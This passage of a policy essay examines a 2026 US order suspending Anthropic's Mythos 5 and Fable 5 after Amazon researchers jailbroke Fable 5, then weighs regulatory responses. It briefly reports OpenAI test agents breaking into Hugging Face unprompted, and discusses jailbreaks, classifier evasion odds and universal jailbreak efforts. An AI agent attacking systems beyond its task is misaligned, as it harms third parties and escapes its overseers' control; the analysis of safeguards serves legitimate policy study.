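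Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to act and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to a Mythos or Fable model.

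The requirement also applied to foreigners living in the United States, because American rules treat giving them controlled technology as a *deemed export*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its staff were foreign. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change that list "at any time". The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write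 standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology. By his account, Anthropic had itself described Mythos's hacking skill as dangerous, and only the safeguards kept the public from using it. A partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted then found a way past them. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

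Officials left rival models alone because they did not think any of them matched Mythos. They may also have suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report of this comes from an anonymous source, and Anthropic says nobody mentioned it in the talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models for a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government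 should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic seems to have had the better argument about the jailbreak itself. Withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep criminals from getting the help that the jailbreak unlocked, because a model anyone could download would also provide it.

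The government had more reason to worry about what might come next. In a short test before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Officials couldn't know on June 12 whether Amazon's finding was also progress towards one. That uncertainty might have justified a few days' pause while experts checked, but it is a weak reason for a worldwide licensing requirement with no end date.

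The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

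Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that this kind of letter did not require their review.

### What defenders and researchers lost

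Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes them as saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She said they had only a short time to do this before attackers caught up.

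Nobody has published a count of the flaws that stayed open because of the shutdown. Partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, so at that pace they would find roughly 15,000 in two weeks. The loss in security was probably much smaller than that, because the partners could still use Opus 4.8 and open-source maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could patch the flaws. A company that finds and fixes flaws in its own code would have lost more.

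Customers also had extra work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool that might pass a request to either model, even indirectly. Partners outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5 because the first organisations to get it back were American.

Medical researchers lost less than one might expect, because Fable 5 had been sending nearly all their biology questions to Opus 4.8, but they did lose Fable 5's help with other work, such as programming. Claude Science, a research tool Anthropic introduced around the time access returned, also ran on existing models such as Opus 4.8, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). The dispute may have done more harm to medicine by delaying the access programme for biologists, which started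 later than planned, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that delay the dispute caused.

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stayed in place after the order ended. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports Moussouris's view that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Other experts feared that developers would start removing defensive skills from their models to avoid the same punishment.

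### Controlling a model or controlling its uses

The June order stopped far more harmless work than hacking. It took Fable 5 away from lawyers comparing contracts as well as from people trying to break into banks. At launch, more than 95 percent of the model's sessions had not triggered any classifier.

Any rule aimed at a whole model affects all of its skills, because the same weights hold the skills for law, biology and hacking. An order to switch off the model would end its use for law and biology as well as for hacking. A government can avoid that loss by restricting uses instead, for example by letting the public use the model but not obtain exploits from it. But such a rule works only as well as the safeguards that enforce it.

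Even a very good safeguard can fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier has an independent 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt to get a model's help with a prohibited use has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and closes the account after five attempts, the chance is about 5 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure, so a skilled attacker's chances are probably higher. A government that relies on rules about uses should therefore also ask how quickly a developer detects repeated attempts.

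It also needs to decide in advance which failures are serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things, and is drafting a common scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
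- how easily other people could discover it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models gave the same help. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on all four. With an agreed scale, the government could have asked Anthropic to fix Amazon's narrow jailbreak while Fable 5 stayed available. But a company has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, so someone else should decide the final score.

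### Testing before release

Under the June 2 executive order, the NSA's director decides which models have enough hacking skill to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, but developers have less freedom to refuse in practice, because Kessler told the House committee that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for companies that stayed out.

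The administration settled the details of its voluntary AI safety tests on August 3, but the official who announced this would not say how the administration would measure hacking skill or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It had still not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy makes sense, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues against accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" when people could ask for verifiable evidence.

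A month's wait matters little for medicine, since a new drug spends years in trials. How much it helps security depends on what testers find in that month. Before Fable 5 came out, the American government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within two days. Accidents can also happen during tests, like the break-in at Hugging Face, and more tests with the safeguards off could lead to more of them unless the rules also specify how testers must contain the model.

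The order directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. If this help reaches the small hospital with the old scanners, its head of computing might gain more from it than from the testing.

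### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. They would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training that was too risky. After making a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan falls short of what PauseAI wants.

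Parts of this plan would apply before anyone outside the company could use a model. An evaluator inside OpenAI would have had the job of looking for problems, and might have noticed before the Hugging Face attack that the agents had impossible tasks or could exchange messages. That is far from certain, since OpenAI's own staff did not prevent the attack.

The wait would delay later models, but it would not stop hospitals or biologists from using a finished one. A developer that normally makes a new model every six months would make about four in three years instead of six if it lost 75 days on each. The real loss would be smaller, because its staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. Patients might hardly notice the delay if drug research depends mainly on trials, but they would lose more if each new model were much better at choosing drug targets.

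Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry, or part of one, shapes the rules to serve itself. He had said the same of Amodei's strategy in August on the podcast *All-In*, according to Fortune (2026), and had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering as early as October 2025.

There is some basis for the charge that large companies can gain from expensive rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about earlier proposals to certify models, points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

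But Amodei's wait would burden the leading companies most, because only they make models strong enough to trigger it. A legislature could also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers with weaker models and by barring companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators. A rule that would have protected Hugging Face is not bad just because Anthropic would profit from it.

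Sacks's position on restrictions has been mixed. He defended the June order, which was much blunter than anything in Amodei's plan, as a reluctant response to Anthropic's refusal. By the end of that month, he was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undermine Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### An international brake

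Rules in one country may let developers elsewhere catch up. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies addressed this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

The letter calls for the ability to slow AI development, which is a smaller demand than slowing it now. If two countries agreed to a limit, each would want a way to check that the other was complying, perhaps by monitoring large data centres. Developing these checks would not hold back medicine, but using them to enforce a slowdown might, because it would also delay whatever medical skill the next models would have. The advantage of slowing every developer is that no company could excuse itself by saying that its rivals would go ahead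 anyway.

The signatories know the technology and presumably had something to lose by signing. Still, governments would have to do the hardest part, and the letter can't make China take part.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks serious enough to affect society on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. One of the four systemic risks it lists is *cyber offence*, which includes making large attacks easier by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

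A company that signs the code writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It tests the model and reports the results and any serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

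This arrangement is milder than the June order because a developer normally has a chance to reduce the risk before the Commission takes the model away. Medical users would keep their access unless the developer's safeguards proved inadequate. The weakness is that each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. The Commission can challenge that choice, but to do so it needs experts who understand the model about as well as its developers do.

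The law also stops at the EU's borders. The Commission can order a developer to stop selling a model in Portugal, but a criminal outside the EU could still use it to attack a Portuguese hospital. The order might then prevent the hospital from using the model to defend itself while attackers still had access to it.

Some American states have their own AI laws. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress in June that would create national rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws. That would spare companies from following many different rules, but weak national rules could leave people with less protection.

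### Limits on open-weight models

A government that wants to limit open-weight models has to act before developers publish the weights. It could require developers to test each model first and keep the weights private if the model's hacking skill is above some level. Biologists could still use the model through the developer, but those who need to run it on their own computers, perhaps to protect patients' data, could not. Such an American rule would not bind Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available and has hacking skill close to that of Mythos 5.

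Lawmakers can more easily control who uses the models in their own country. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report, covered that month by The Record, on the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies. The report calls the spread a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends banning them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead.

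A ban like that addresses dependence on China much better than it addresses hacking. Losing access to federal contracts won't deter a criminal who downloads Kimi to attack a hospital. If lawmakers counted hospitals as sensitive infrastructure, the small hospital could lose a cheap tool for checking its own systems, and perhaps a medical tool as well, while attackers could still use the banned models. Stronger American open models would give the hospital a replacement, but criminals could download those too.

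The June order also gave foreign companies a reason to keep open-weight models as a hedge, so it may have helped the Chinese developers whom American lawmakers were trying to hold back in November.

### Liability

A government can also let developers decide for themselves and make them pay for the damage they cause. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

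In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the usual idea of negligence into a formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution even though:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better containment for a test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. *P* is then 4 percentage points, and the precaution prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so the company should pay for it.

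A company that expects to escape most lawsuits has less reason to take the precaution. If victims can prove who attacked them only one time in four, it saves the company just $1 million in expected damages, which is less than the precaution costs. This is a serious problem with AI attacks, because victims may not notice them. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to report incidents.

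Attacks that nobody ordered are also hard to deal with under current law. The June 2 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, but the main American hacking law generally requires intent to get in without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had that intent. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, has called for legal accountability for AI agents. One way would be to make companies liable for what their agents do, much as employers often have to pay for harm that their staff cause at work.

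Unlike the June order, liability doesn't take models away from medical users. Companies worried about lawsuits might still tighten their filters and block more biologists and defenders doing legitimate work. Liability also does little about models that foreign companies publish, since an American hospital would struggle to collect damages from a developer in China.

### Who gets a say

| Demand | Who decides | Effect on medical use | Effect on hacking risk |
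|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Commerce Department | Stops all use of the model | Removes one model; others remain |
| Voluntary testing | Developers and the NSA | Short delay | Finds some weak safeguards |
| Amodei's plan | Congress, then regulators | Later models arrive more slowly | Could stop a dangerous model before training |
| International pacing | Governments together | None until they use it | Could slow all developers who take part |
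| European code | Developers, under the Commission | Small unless a model is withdrawn | Forces developers to plan for cyber offence |
| Ban on Chinese open models in sensitive work | Congress and federal agencies | Some hospitals might lose cheap tools | Criminals keep their copies |
| Liability | Courts | Filters may become stricter | Rewards care, including during tests |

The June order gave the public very little say. Officials acted through a private letter to one company, on evidence they did not publish. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had to ask Lutnick afterwards what standard his department had used, whether other models had the same skill, and who would decide when the public got Fable 5 back. Voluntary testing also leaves the public out, because the NSA's threshold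 comes from a classified process and companies choose whether to submit their models.

A law gives people more influence, since they can vote against the legislators who passed it. Amodei's plan would need a law, and so would a ban on Chinese models that went beyond the government's own contracts. The elected European Parliament approved the AI Act, so voters in Portugal had some indirect say over rules for models built in California, but they had none over the June order. Most of the decisions that follow a law are still technical ones made by companies and officials. A regulator could make these decisions somewhat more open to the public by publishing its reasons and hearing from hospitals and patients before it approves a model.

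People who have already been harmed can go to court. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its own losses, and a state can sue on behalf of residents who couldn't do so alone. In some cases a jury would decide whether the company had been careful enough. However, a patient who is at risk but hasn't been harmed usually can't sue, so she has to rely on legislators and regulators to prevent the harm.
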